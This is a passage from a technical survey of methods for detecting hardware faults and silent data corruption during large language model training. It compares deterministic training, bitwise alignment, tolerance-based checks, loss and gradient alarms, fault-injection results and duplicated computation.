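- **Numbers very close to zero.** Apple GPUs replace the smallest representable values, known as subnormals, with zero. NVIDIA GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.
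- **Random numbers.** The same seed produces different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, so random choices made during training will differ.

### Deterministic settings and their cost

The usual answer is to enforce bitwise determinism, so that the same inputs and configuration always give the same bits. Zheng and colleagues describe the settings that ByteDance uses:

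| Area | What the settings do |
|---|---|
| Random choices | Record or regenerate the same data order and other random sequences |
| Choice of kernel | Turn on PyTorch's deterministic algorithms, and turn off autotuning and the libraries' own selection rules |
| Addition within a GPU | Run atomic additions in a fixed sequence and assign rows of data to fixed processors |
| Mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model | Use rewritten kernels that route tokens and add up results in a fixed order |
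| Communication | Lock the all-reduce algorithm and the number of channels, and replay messages in their recorded order |

ByteDance keeps these settings on during ordinary training. If engineers turned them on only for a replay, the replay would use different arithmetic from the step under investigation.

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work at the same company, adds some less obvious requirements. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, gives reproducible results only with a fixed workspace in memory and the same software version, GPU architecture and number of active processors. The grouping of gradients into messages must also stay the same. A job that restarts from a checkpoint must restore its random-number state and its position in the data, as well as the parameters and optimizer state.

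Zheng and colleagues report that deterministic training at ByteDance changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. The saving is plausible, since a problem that repeats exactly is much easier to trace. But the paper gives debugging time only as a ratio and doesn't report the number of incidents or hours used to calculate it.

In other systems, the overhead depends heavily on how much has to match. Rhyner and colleagues compare the overheads reported for several of them, including NVIDIA's Megatron Core training software and two research systems, EasyScale and TBIK. The table combines these figures with ByteDance's.

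| What must give the same bits | System | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one configuration | ByteDance's settings | Under 0.01% |
| Repeated runs of one configuration | Megatron Core | 2% |
| Different numbers of replicas, one GPU type | EasyScale | Under 1% |
| Different numbers of replicas, several GPU types | EasyScale | 236% |
| Different tensor-parallel layouts | TBIK | 22% to 63% |
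| Different layouts and GPU vendors | CertiSum | 11.8% to 60.5% |
| Different kinds of processor | OPEN-1B | 5.2 to 6.8 times the running time |

These systems use different models and number formats, so small differences between rows mean little. Overall, repeating a run on the same GPU type and layout adds little overhead, but getting runs to agree across layouts or hardware usually adds a lot. ByteDance's result is for the same GPU type and layout, and NVIDIA's figure of 2% suggests that the low overhead isn't a fluke.

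Other developers' overhead could still exceed 0.01%. ByteDance wrote its own deterministic kernels, and the time per step doesn't include that work. Locking the communication pattern also prevents NCCL from adapting to a damaged network, which could slow a job. In Rhyner and colleagues' tests, CertiSum ran up to 1.24 times as fast as ordinary bfloat16 training but up to 1.70 times as fast as deterministic bfloat16 training, which suggests that determinism slowed their bfloat16 software noticeably.

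### Bitwise alignment

Once healthy runs match exactly, engineers can investigate very small differences. Zhou and colleagues call their version of this bitwise alignment. Their software records an XOR fingerprint before and after each meaningful operation in the model, such as an attention block, in both a suspect run and a reference run. It then pairs the fingerprints from the two runs, allowing for operations that were merged or reordered in one of them. Engineers can start looking for the cause at the first pair that differs.

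In one of their cases, an alarm on the gradient norm went off after more than 3,000 steps of a training run on about a thousand GPUs. Engineers investigated for five days without progress. The cause was a race condition (threads accessing the same data without coordinating) in a kernel that computes gradients for the table of token representations. It corrupted a few rows, and only when rare patterns of tokens appeared. The loss was identical to that of a correct run up to step 3,080 and differed by only 0.00001 at step 3,081.

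A check that allowed for the thousandths of variation caused by network topology would have missed that difference. With bitwise alignment, engineers traced the same problem in about 15 minutes. Zhou and colleagues also tested their method without the deterministic settings on 20 production failures, using tolerances instead of exact comparison. The method pinpointed 10 of the 20 causes with a tolerance of 0.00001, but only 7 with a tolerance of 0.001.

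The method requires deciding which variation is harmless. Zhou and colleagues control random seeds, library kernels and the order of the all-reduce. They don't control custom kernels, and they treat it as a bug if one gives different bits when its threads run in a different order. This rule is sensible for a company that can rewrite its kernels, but a developer who uses somebody else's attention kernel with atomic additions would get alarms from healthy hardware.

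Even at ByteDance, a new model or type of hardware typically produced 2 to 10 harmless mismatches at first, for example in padding that the model never uses. Engineers needed two or three minutes to dismiss each one and could add a rule to ignore it. After that, there were no false alarms in the 20 failures.

Exact comparison can also expose defective chips. A light version that checks only communication between machines slowed training by about 1% and found 21 machines with silent corruption, all of which had passed the vendors' health checks. The versions for debugging software check many more operations and added 25% to 44% to training time, or 78% to 94% when they checked every operation.

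A replay can match its reference because the fault is no longer present. In one incident, a failure on 1,024 machines did not recur in a replay on 512 because the smaller job left out the faulty machine. The fingerprint can also miss a change: one model had two identical copies of a table, so the same change to both would have cancelled out in the fingerprint.

This evidence isn't independent of Zheng and colleagues' results. Both papers describe ByteDance's systems, and they share several authors.

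### Exact agreement across different hardware

Deterministic settings normally reproduce a result only on the same GPU model. Donaghy and colleagues wanted outsiders to check a training step on whatever hardware they had, including Apple laptops. They wrote a library that adds numbers in the same order on all hardware, never fuses multiplication with addition, and replaces subnormals with zero on every chip because Apple's GPUs do so. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position, so the result doesn't depend on how many threads share the work.

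A replayed step must also use the same training examples as the original. In ordinary training software, changing the number of replicas usually changes which examples go into each batch. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by defining a single sequence of examples before dividing it among the machines, so one machine can replay a step that a whole cluster originally performed. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model this way, with the high overhead shown in the table above.

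CertiSum avoids rounding during the sum, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. In MXFP4, the terms of a sum are all whole-number multiples of some common unit. If the absolute values of those whole numbers total less than 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, every partial sum fits into float32's 24 significant bits and the chip never has to round.

For example, (10⁶ + 1) − 10⁶ and (10⁶ − 10⁶) + 1 both give 1 in float32. The absolute values total 2,000,001, well below the limit. In the example with 10⁸, they total 200,000,001, which is above the limit, and the order changes the result.

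Adding up the absolute values for every sum would be slow, so Rhyner and colleagues estimate an upper limit on the total from statistics that the software collects while converting numbers to MXFP4. If the estimate is too high to guarantee an exact answer, the software recomputes the sum with a slower exact method. In their test model, 99.2% of matrix-product entries needed no more than 24 bits. Across 200 training steps, the parameters and optimizer state matched bit for bit between AMD and NVIDIA GPUs.

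This works because 4-bit numbers leave many spare bits in a 24-bit sum. A bfloat16 number has eight significant bits and a much wider range of sizes, which means far fewer sums would pass the test. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports bit-identical results from a model's linear layers on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, for inference in bfloat16 and float32. This result doesn't cover attention or any of the backward pass.

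### Reproducing the original GPU's arithmetic

A checker can imitate the chip that did the original work, so that chips don't all have to calculate in the same way. The training run then keeps its fast kernels, and the checker does the extra work. Badash and colleagues built a simulator that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the matrix multiplication of NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the specialised units that do most of a GPU's arithmetic.

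NVIDIA doesn't publish every detail of how these units add and round, so the researchers worked it out with specially chosen inputs. To find the order of addition, they set a group of terms to large values, around 2²⁰, that cancel exactly, and set all the other terms to tiny values, around 2⁻²⁰. If the chip adds up the group by itself, the large values cancel before the tiny ones are added, and the answer is the same as if the group had been zero. If the chip mixes the group with other terms, some of the tiny values are lost to rounding. Repeating this for every possible group reveals the order.

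Other tests showed that Tensor Cores cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. Their arithmetic also differs between GPU generations. A Tensor Core on an Ampere GPU, such as the A100, adds 16 products in two stages and keeps 24 bits, while one on a newer Hopper GPU adds all 16 in one stage and keeps 25.

The simulator matched the hardware on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. Badash and colleagues report that the L40S generation uses the same addition structure as Ampere, yet their opening example gives different answers on the L40S and the A100, which is an Ampere card. The two cards may have been running different kernels, in which case knowing the GPU model wouldn't be enough to predict the result.

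For large matrices, the hardware fixes the order of addition only within a small tile, and software decides how to combine the tiles. Badash and colleagues knew that order because they tested against kernels they had written themselves. Someone checking another party's training run would need to know the exact kernel to reproduce it.

Cankaya emulated a complete forward pass through a four-billion-parameter language model, predicting every bit of the results on several NVIDIA GPUs. The emulator has to combine tiles in the same order as each kernel, and it needs lookup tables for functions that the chips approximate. The table for exponentials alone takes up 4 gigabytes. The operator has to record the GPU model, software versions, parallel layout and batch size, most of which stay constant.

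Neither emulator covers a whole training step. The backward pass would need the same detailed work, emulation would fail on atomic additions, and the auditor would need a record of the all-reduce order. Where emulation does work, it allows no numerical error, so the auditor can detect even a single wrong bit. Another way to reproduce a GPU's results is to save a log of its rounding decisions for the auditor, but this takes a lot of storage.

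### Accepting a tolerance

Instead of requiring exact agreement, a checker can also accept any difference small enough to come from rounding. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) does this for inference on hardware that the user doesn't control. It checks each operation separately, because a limit for the whole model would be far too loose.

One of their limits comes from theory and resembles the textbook tolerance for checksums, except that u is now half the relative spacing of the number format. For a sum that takes k additions, the error is at most γ times the total of the terms' absolute values, where

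γ = ku / (1 − ku)

For 4,096 numbers in float32, γ is about 0.00024, which is the limit if every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction. If the errors partly cancel, a limit of about 4u√k, or 0.000015, holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. This limit is 16 times tighter.

To set the other limit, Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and several types of GPU, recorded how much each operation's results differed, and tripled the largest differences. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical worst case.

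They then attacked their own system, changing intermediate results to make the model give a chosen wrong answer while keeping every change within the limit. The table shows how often this succeeded. The ranges reflect how close the wrong answer was to being the model's top choice before the attack.

| Limit | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical worst case | 14.6% to 58.6% | 6.4% to 12.6% |
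| Theoretical, with partial cancellation | 0% | 0.6% to 2.4% |
| Measured, even when tripled again | 0% | 0% |

The measured limits also raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs. So a mathematically proven tolerance can be much less secure than a measured one, because it has to allow for rounding errors that hardly ever happen.

Training would be a harder test than inference, because an attacker can add a small error at every step instead of having only one forward pass in which to change the answer. Suppose each step can shift a parameter by one millionth without being detected. If the shifts have random signs, as rounding errors roughly do, they add up to about 0.0003 after 100,000 steps, compared with 0.1 if an attacker always pushes in the same direction. This simple sum ignores how training responds to changed parameters, but it shows why a tolerance that is safe for one step may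 not be safe for a whole run.

The number format is another obstacle because Yao and colleagues used float32, and bfloat16 needs a far looser tolerance. Their theory also assumes that chips round to the nearest value, but Badash and colleagues found that Tensor Cores don't. Cutting off digits always moves a positive number down, so the errors cancel less than the tighter formula requires. Measured limits avoid that assumption, but they would need regular updates during training because the parameters keep changing.

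The three approaches therefore suit different situations:

| Approach | What it assumes | Which errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce determinism | The same GPU model, software, layout and order of addition, unless special kernels remove the differences | Errors that repeat identically, and the rare changes that leave a fingerprint the same |
| Reproduce the original GPU's arithmetic | A known GPU model and kernel, with no atomic additions | Errors in operations that the emulator leaves out |
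| Accept a tolerance | Limits that cover all honest hardware | Any error within the limit, including a deliberate one |

For detecting accidental faults in a company's own cluster, deterministic computation is the best choice, because the company controls the configuration and already owns matching GPUs. Where an exact comparison is possible, it is also better than allowing a tolerance, which could miss small errors like those Ma and colleagues measured on defective machines.

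### Replicas that differ by design

Everything so far assumes replicas are meant to hold identical parameters after each step, but some training methods drop that requirement to save communication. With partial averaging, replicas combine only some of their parameters at a time, or combine them with only a few neighbours. Other methods let each replica train alone for many steps before averaging. With lossy transport, the network drops late or missing packets instead of resending them, so replicas can receive slightly different sums.

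In these systems, fingerprints normally differ between synchronisation points. An equality test therefore has to wait for a point where every replica is supposed to receive the same complete set of parameters. Synchronisation needs reliable transport, or the replicas may never match exactly. The test should also cover only what the replicas have synchronised, because some methods leave each replica with its own optimizer state.

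Comparing replicas only after they average their parameters can miss a fault. Suppose two replicas start with a parameter at 1.00 and train separately for 100 steps. Replica 1 reaches 0.95 and replica 2 reaches 0.93, so both continue from the average, 0.94. If a fault had taken replica 2 to 0.83 instead, both would continue from 0.89. Their fingerprints would match in either case, as they do in ordinary training after the replicas average in a wrong gradient.

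To catch that fault, each replica has to save a fingerprint of its parameters before the averaging. Another machine can then replay the 100 steps since the previous synchronisation point, with the same data and deterministic settings, and compare its result with the fingerprint. Under lossy transport, the replay also needs a record of which packets each replica did not receive, because different missing packets would give different parameters even on healthy hardware.

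## What loss and gradient-norm alarms catch in fault experiments

Unlike exact comparison, an alarm on the loss or gradient norm doesn't need deterministic software or a second computation of the same step. Every training job already calculates both numbers, so engineers only have to decide how big a jump is suspicious. But many hardware faults leave both numbers looking normal, and the numbers sometimes jump during healthy training.

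Production records can't be used to count the faults that a loss or gradient-norm alarm misses, because unnoticed faults aren't recorded. Researchers therefore train on hardware known to be defective, or corrupt values on purpose (fault injection), and compare the result with a clean run.

### Real defective machines

Ma and colleagues paired each of their fifteen defective machines with a healthy one and trained the same model on both at once. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, and all the healthy machines produced identical bits, so any difference within a pair came from the defective hardware.

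Errors build on each other during training, so the researchers first isolated them by copying the healthy machine's results over the defective machine's after every attention and feed-forward block (the two main parts of each layer). On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values coming out of attention in the forward pass were wrong. On several others, fewer than one in a hundred million were wrong, and three machines made no errors in this test. At the worst moment on one machine, the wrong values were off by an average of more than 100 times their correct size.

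The researchers then copied only the parameters, once per step, and compared the gradients. The worst error was the 5.1% mentioned earlier, which can change the gradient norm by at most 5.1%. Ordinary variation between batches would usually hide a change of that size.

Finally, Ma and colleagues let each pair train freely for 2,500 steps, and the parameters drifted apart even though the loss curves looked normal. One machine matched its partner exactly until about step 450 and then drifted quickly. Most machines drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors millions of times more often than others. Ma and colleagues suggest that once a fault pushes training onto a slightly different path, the two paths separate by themselves. Harmless rounding differences can also cause drift, so drift alone doesn't prove that the model is worse.

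On most machines, fine-tuning an existing seven-billion-parameter model produced a model about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Its answers usually differed from the healthy model's no more often than they would after a different shuffle of the training data, although on one of the six tasks several machines exceeded that level. On one question-answering task, the loss spiked on several machines. Some runs recovered, but on one machine the spike came near the end of training, and the finished model scored zero. A loss alarm would have caught that failure, but not the drift in the pretraining runs.

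Ma and colleagues suggest several reasons why checksums on the matrix products missed the corruption on 14 of the 15 machines. The errors may have been smaller than the tolerance, and the checks may have slowed the chips enough to make them fail less often. One machine produced a wrong gradient at every step when the researchers synchronised only the parameters, but hardly any errors when they stopped to compare every block.

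The errors may also have occurred outside the matrix products. Results from Zheng and colleagues support this explanation. Of 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance, only 17% produced their first error in an ordinary matrix multiplication. They examined four GPUs with such errors more closely, and all four did 16-bit matrix arithmetic correctly but made errors in other number formats.

### Which injected faults do damage

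Fault injection lets researchers choose where an error occurs. Altenbernd and colleagues used it while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU. Their tool flips a chosen bit in a number as it enters a matrix-multiply instruction, then restores the original value, so the stored input stays correct while the error spreads as it would from a faulty multiplier.

They first tried every bit position on the smallest model, corrupting about one step in ten for 1,000 steps. Only the upper five of bfloat16's eight exponent bits mattered:

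| Bit flipped | Largest change to the number | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Mantissa | Half its size | None noticeable |
| Sign | Reverses the sign | None noticeable |
| Exponent bits 0 to 2 | 16 times larger | None noticeable |
| Exponent bits 3 and 4 | 65,536 times larger | Higher loss |
| Exponent bits 5 to 7 | 2¹²⁸ times larger | NaN |

Injecting faults into each kind of matrix multiplication separately showed that nearly all the measurable damage came from the backward pass. The gradient norm was normally about 2, but faults in the backward pass pushed it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity. Faults in the forward pass left the norm at its usual level, but some produced attention scores as large as 3 × 10²⁰. Attention scores normally change smoothly from step to step, so a sudden jump in the largest one is strong evidence of corruption.

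The loss depended heavily on how often faults occurred. After 1,000 steps, the clean model had a loss of 4.30. The loss was 7.38 with a fault at every step, 4.77 with one in ten steps, 4.33 with one in a hundred, and 4.30 with one in a thousand.

### When clipping removes the whole gradient

Gradient clipping prevented the worst outcome, in which a single corrupted gradient could make AdamW's running average of squared gradients infinite, so that the affected parameters stopped changing.

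But clipping has its own failure. It scales down an oversized gradient by the factor

limit / norm

When the norm is infinite, this factor is zero, and the whole gradient becomes zero. No entry has to be infinite for this to happen. Calculating the norm involves squaring each entry, and in float32 the square of any number above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ is too large to represent. (If an entry really is infinite, multiplying it by zero gives NaN instead.)

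In data-parallel training, one chip could therefore discard the work of thousands for that step. The parameters would still move, because AdamW also uses its average of past gradients. With this experiment's settings, the next update would be about 90% as large as the previous one and in the same direction. Losing one step should do little harm, but a chip that caused this repeatedly would stall training, so an alarm should use the gradient norm from before clipping.

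### Faults that stay for the whole run

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then trained a small GPT-2 language model on 16 GPUs and replayed, on one of them, the patterns that the chip's own protections had missed. They varied the share of steps affected from 0.1% to 100% across 7,664 runs.

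The damaged runs behaved in four ways:

- The loss jumped but recovered.
- Jumps became so frequent that the loss kept rising.
- The loss settled above its normal level without any NaN values.
- The loss looked normal while the parameters drifted.

A simple alarm can catch the first two cases. In the third, the loss is too high, but engineers in a real run have no clean copy of the run to compare it with. The fourth has no effect on the loss that an alarm could detect.

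The number format strongly affected how visible the damage was. For the smaller of their two models, with 124 million parameters, the runs ended as follows:

| Format | Normal result | Worse model, no crash | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit float16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| 16-bit bfloat16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

"Normal" here means that perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, stayed within 1% of the clean result. With 8-bit numbers, almost every harmful fault stopped the run, which is inconvenient but easier to detect than a slightly worse model.

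Faults in up to 1% of steps left perplexity normal. Even with a fault at every step, the median float16 run finished with a perplexity of 28.58, against 28.54 for a clean run, but the worst 5% of those runs finished above 192. Some models with normal perplexity did worse on two language tests, so even the final loss can understate the damage.

Errors in the weight gradients did little harm, while errors in the outputs of the forward pass or in the gradients passed between layers did more. A likely reason is that a wrong entry in a weight gradient affects one parameter, while a wrong value passed between layers can affect thousands. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to averaging across GPUs, which dilutes errors in the weight gradients. That explanation seems less likely because every error on the faulty GPU reaches the other replicas through the same average.

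### An alarm on the size of the update

Engineers can also monitor the optimizer's running averages. In *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators*, He (2023) ran over 2.9 million fault-injection experiments on various neural networks and identified the conditions under which a fault disrupts training. The resulting check, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, raises an alarm if the optimizer's gradient history exceeds a calculated bound. A running average can't exceed the largest value that went into it, so a value larger than correct gradients could produce must be an error. The check also bounds the running variance in normalisation layers.

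This took 24 to 32 lines of code and slowed training by at most 0.025%. It suits language models less well, because their normalisation layers usually keep no running variance and, according to Altenbernd and colleagues, the models' gradients vary too much for the bound to be easy to justify.

Altenbernd and colleagues instead watch for sudden changes in the size of the update. Apart from weight decay and a correction that matters mainly early in training, AdamW's update to each parameter is

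U = η m / (√v + ε)

where m and v are the running averages of the parameter's gradients and of their squares, η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The detector calculates the root mean square of U (the square root of the average of U²) for each group of parameters. The largest of these values is R. The detector raises an alarm if

ΔR > μ / (α √ΔG)

- ΔR is the change in R since the previous step, ignoring its sign.
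- μ is the average ΔR during warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate rises.
- ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm before clipping, or zero if the norm fell.
- α sets the sensitivity. The researchers chose 0.05.

If the norm rises by 1, ΔR must be more than 20 times its warm-up average to set off the alarm. If the norm rises by 100, twice the average is enough. If the norm doesn't rise, the threshold is infinite, so no change in R can set off the alarm. A separate rule raises an alarm for any norm that is infinite or NaN.

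The detector can also miss faults that affect only a few parameters. Suppose one parameter's gradient is far larger than all its earlier gradients. With the AdamW settings used here, m becomes about 0.1 times that gradient and √v about 0.032 times it, so U is about 3.2η no matter how large the error is. One such update in a group of a million parameters hardly changes the group's root mean square.

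Altenbernd and colleagues tested the detector over 10,000 steps. Faults occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. After each alarm, they recomputed the latest step.

| Evaluation loss | 60M parameters | 350M parameters | 1.3B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Faults | 3.61 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| Faults, with detection and recomputation | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |

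Without recomputation, the faults set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. The detector added about 1% to the time per step and raised no false alarms in the clean runs.

These faults were relatively easy to detect because the researchers chose the two matrix multiplications where faults did the most damage, and flipped bits that can multiply a number by 65,536 or about four billion.

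They also switched the fault off during recomputation. The table therefore shows that training recovers when a bad step is redone correctly, but not that a defective GPU would redo it correctly. Altenbernd and colleagues expect a faulty rerun to give a different result, because the GPU schedules its work differently each time. A different result would reveal the fault, but it could also be wrong unless the rerun used another GPU.

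### Innocent causes of spikes

A more sensitive alarm would catch more faults, but healthy training also produces spikes. A batch of garbled or highly repetitive text can cause one, and so can a learning rate that is too high. AdamW can also contribute, because if a parameter's gradients have been tiny for a long time, v is tiny too, and a gradient of ordinary size then causes an unusually large update.

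Rerunning training from the same checkpoint is one way to tell the causes apart. If the software is deterministic, a spike caused by the data or the settings will return at the same step. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which engineers started ten runs from one checkpoint and a defective GPU caused six to spike, some at completely different steps, while others ran normally.

A fault and an innocent cause can combine to produce a loss spike. Ma and colleagues found that machines that caused loss spikes when fine-tuning on one task trained smoothly on another. They conclude that a fault's effect depends partly on how sensitive the training task is to small disturbances.

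### Comparing each replica with the others

Some faults do lasting harm without causing a noticeable spike in the loss. Xia and colleagues injected faults into one component at a time in two small language models, and measured both the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end of training. Faults in the feed-forward block or in attention's V input made the loss jump, but later correct updates repaired most of the damage. Faults in Q and K barely changed the loss at the time but did lasting damage.

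The attention weights still sum to 1, so the attention output stays a normal size. But the weights are now too high for the wrong tokens, and the model learns from the resulting output.

For faults in Q and K, the researchers' system, TrainSDC, uses the double computation described earlier. For other faults in the forward pass, it compares replicas. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention and feed-forward blocks to a running total called the residual stream. TrainSDC measures how much each addition changes the size of that total:

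g = log(size after) − log(size before)

where "size" is the root mean square of the values. For each replica, TrainSDC subtracts the median g of all the other replicas. The replicas hold the same parameters, so any change that affects them all cancels out. Leaving a replica out of its own median prevents a faulty one from shifting the value it is compared with.

TrainSDC then divides the difference by the typical spread of recent differences, which it estimates as 1.4826 times their median distance from the middle value. It raises an alarm if the highest score passes a threshold and is at least 1.5 times the second highest. (A second test applies the same rule to the size of the difference itself.)

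Suppose five replicas have g values of 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and the sixth has 0.60. The median of the first five is 0.10, so the sixth differs by 0.50. If recent differences centred on zero, with a median distance from zero of 0.01, the score is 0.50 / 0.0148, or about 34. The minimum thresholds in the experiments ranged from about 10 to 25, so a score of 34 would normally set off the alarm.

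The share of forward-pass faults that TrainSDC caught depended on how many values each fault corrupted:

| Values corrupted per fault | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

These figures include the double computation of Q and K, which caught every fault it covered. In a smaller trial, the median test alone caught 17 of 48 ten-value faults in the Llama model and 7 of 48 in the Qwen model. Most of the faults TrainSDC missed were small, and more of the missed faults were in attention scores and weights than in any other component.

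The two checks raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps, or about 61 per 100,000. One false alarm is too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 340 per 100,000 steps. The experiment also used only six GPUs. A job with thousands of replicas might have more false alarms, because the test uses the highest score among the replicas, and with more replicas, one is more likely to process unusual data.

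Repeating a step after each of the 61 alarms would add only 0.06% to the computation for 100,000 steps. At ten seconds per step, those steps take less than 12 days, during which a large job might have one or two real corruptions. Most of the alarms would therefore probably be false, so engineers could reasonably repeat a step after every alarm, but not remove a GPU each time.

### Which protection left the least damage

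Xia and colleagues also compared TrainSDC with other alarms. The table shows how much higher the final loss was than in a clean run.

| Protection | 10 values, Llama | 10 values, Qwen | 100,000 values, Llama | 100,000 values, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 | 0.0230 | Infinite or NaN | Infinite or NaN |
| Alarm on infinite or NaN values | 0.0172 | 0.0230 | 0.118 | 0.127 |
| Loss-spike alarm | 0.0172 | 0.0217 | 0.115 | 0.125 |
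| Update alarm of Altenbernd and colleagues | 0.0108 | 0.0139 | 0.0054 | 0.0038 |
| TrainSDC | Under 0.0001 | Under 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |

The loss-spike alarm did almost nothing against small faults. The update alarm left less damage when the faults were larger, presumably because larger faults set it off more reliably. The update alarm slowed training by 11% to 12% in these experiments, compared with about 1% in its inventors' tests, so its overhead depends on the implementation or the training setup. TrainSDC's overhead was 1.65% for the Llama model and 6.76% for the Qwen model.

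TrainSDC's success against small faults comes mainly from scaling the loss, with little contribution from its alarms. It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, then divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before clipping. This leaves the correct update unchanged but reduces the damage from bit flips during the backward pass. For example, flipping exponent bit 4 of a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ makes it 65,536 times larger. After the scaling, that bit is already 1, so the same flip makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, which does much less harm.

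On the Llama model with ten-value faults, this scaling alone reduced the final damage from 0.0172 to 0.0003. The median test alone reduced it to 0.0144, and double computation of Q and K alone reduced it to 0.0169. Against 100,000-value faults, scaling alone failed, and the system needed all three parts.

This was a severe test, with 813 faults in 814 steps. The researchers switched fault injection off during the replays, as Altenbernd and colleagues did.

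### Coverage and delay in larger tests

Zheng and colleagues compared alarms on production workloads with models of 50 billion and 150 billion parameters. In one test, they injected faults by changing an operation's inputs or outputs. In the other, they used records of defective GPUs. They measured coverage (the share of faults or defective GPUs caught) and detection latency (the number of steps from a corruption to its alarm).

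| Alarm | Injected faults caught | Average latency | Real defective GPUs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 16% | 127 steps | 25%, combined with gradient norm |
| Gradient norm | 17% | 109 steps | 25%, combined with loss |
| Bounds from He | 33% | 25 steps | 50% |

According to the text accompanying these results, the bounds' coverage is below 50%, so the last figure may be slightly too high. The average latencies can include only faults that an alarm caught. By the time a loss alarm went off, training had typically applied more than a hundred further updates after the corrupted one, which affects how far back engineers have to roll the training run.

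The 25% figure for real GPUs may also be optimistic. The comparison covers defective GPUs that ByteDance had already identified, often because a job had crashed or its loss had behaved strangely. Defective GPUs that caused no visible trouble are less likely to be in the sample.

Even widespread corruption can be hard to see in the loss. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of tensor values by either 1% or 10%. At first, the loss differed from that of an unmodified run by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to detect over the next 6,000 steps. An engineer without the unmodified run would have had little reason to suspect a fault.

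### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of error tested, because an alarm that works very well on errors that produce enormous gradients can be useless on errors that change the gradient much less. Altenbernd and colleagues tested their detector on flips of high exponent bits, which often produce enormous gradients. Errors on the machines that Ma and colleagues used changed the gradient by at most 5.1%.

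Experiments that inject a fault every step or every hundred steps produce clear results quickly, but a large production job may go a week or more without a fault. The high rates aren't completely unrealistic, though, because a single defective GPU can make errors frequently once it starts to fail.

Faults can also be easier to detect in small experiments than in large jobs. Suppose the correct gradient has a norm of 2 and a fault adds an error of norm 100 at right angles to it. On a single GPU, the norm jumps to about 100. If the fault affects one of 1,000 replicas, averaging shrinks the error to 0.1 and the norm rises only to 2.0025. The full jump would still be visible to an alarm that checks each replica's gradient before averaging. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest running their detector this way, but they tested it only on one GPU.

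Researchers also use different standards for harm. In Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, the final loss of clean 1,000-step runs varied by about 0.006 between random starting points, so they couldn't attribute smaller changes to a fault. *LLM-PRISM* uses a 1% limit on perplexity, which is equivalent to a change in loss of about 0.01. Xia and colleagues repeated clean runs from the same starting point and found that the losses differed by less than 0.0005. A fault in the forward pass that raised the final loss by 0.003 would therefore count as harmless in the first two studies and as lasting damage in the third.

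Coverage also depends on whether harmless faults count as misses. Suppose 100 faults occur, only 20 harm the model, and an alarm catches 16 of those 20 and none of the others. Its coverage is 16% of all faults but 80% of harmful ones. Altenbernd and colleagues do not report standard recall for this reason, while Zheng and colleagues count every injected fault. Engineers who only want to protect the current model can ignore the harmless faults, but these faults matter when looking for a defective GPU, because the same chip may cause a harmful one later.

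## The measured cost of computing updates twice

Many faults leave the loss and gradient norm looking normal. A more thorough check, called dual modular redundancy, is to do every calculation twice and compare the results, which exposes any error that doesn't repeat exactly. It works on every kind of operation, including the nonlinear ones where checksums fail, and in deterministic software it needs no allowance for rounding differences. However, it doubles the computation.

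Doubling the computation usually doesn't double the training time, because GPUs spend part of each step waiting for data from other GPUs. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on up to 32 NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Computation took up 32% of each step for Mistral-Large and 21% for Llama-4-Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. Doing all of the computation twice should therefore make a Mistral-Large step about 32% longer. Across the tests, plain duplication lengthened training by 22% to 53%.

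A job that spends less time waiting would pay more. If computation took up 80% of each step, plain duplication would add about 80%.

### Reusing the forward pass that training already repeats

SpareTrain's first saving comes from activation checkpointing, the memory-saving repeat of the forward pass mentioned earlier. The software stores only a few activations (the intermediate results of the forward pass) and recomputes the rest when the backward pass needs them.

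Suppose four operations, F1 to F4, turn an input A0 into A1, A2, A3 and finally A4. The check works as follows:

1. In the forward pass, the GPU runs F1 to F4 and keeps only A0 and A4.
2. In the backward pass, it starts again from A0 and runs F1 to F3 to recover A1 to A3. It doesn't normally rerun F4, because it still has A4.
3. SpareTrain reruns F4 as well and compares the new A4 with the old one.

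The check adds one operation instead of four. An error in any of the four operations, in either run, will usually change A4. The comparison happens before the optimizer changes the parameters, so the job can still discard the step. If F4 involves slow communication, rerunning it can take more time than the method saves, in which case SpareTrain uses plain duplication for that group.

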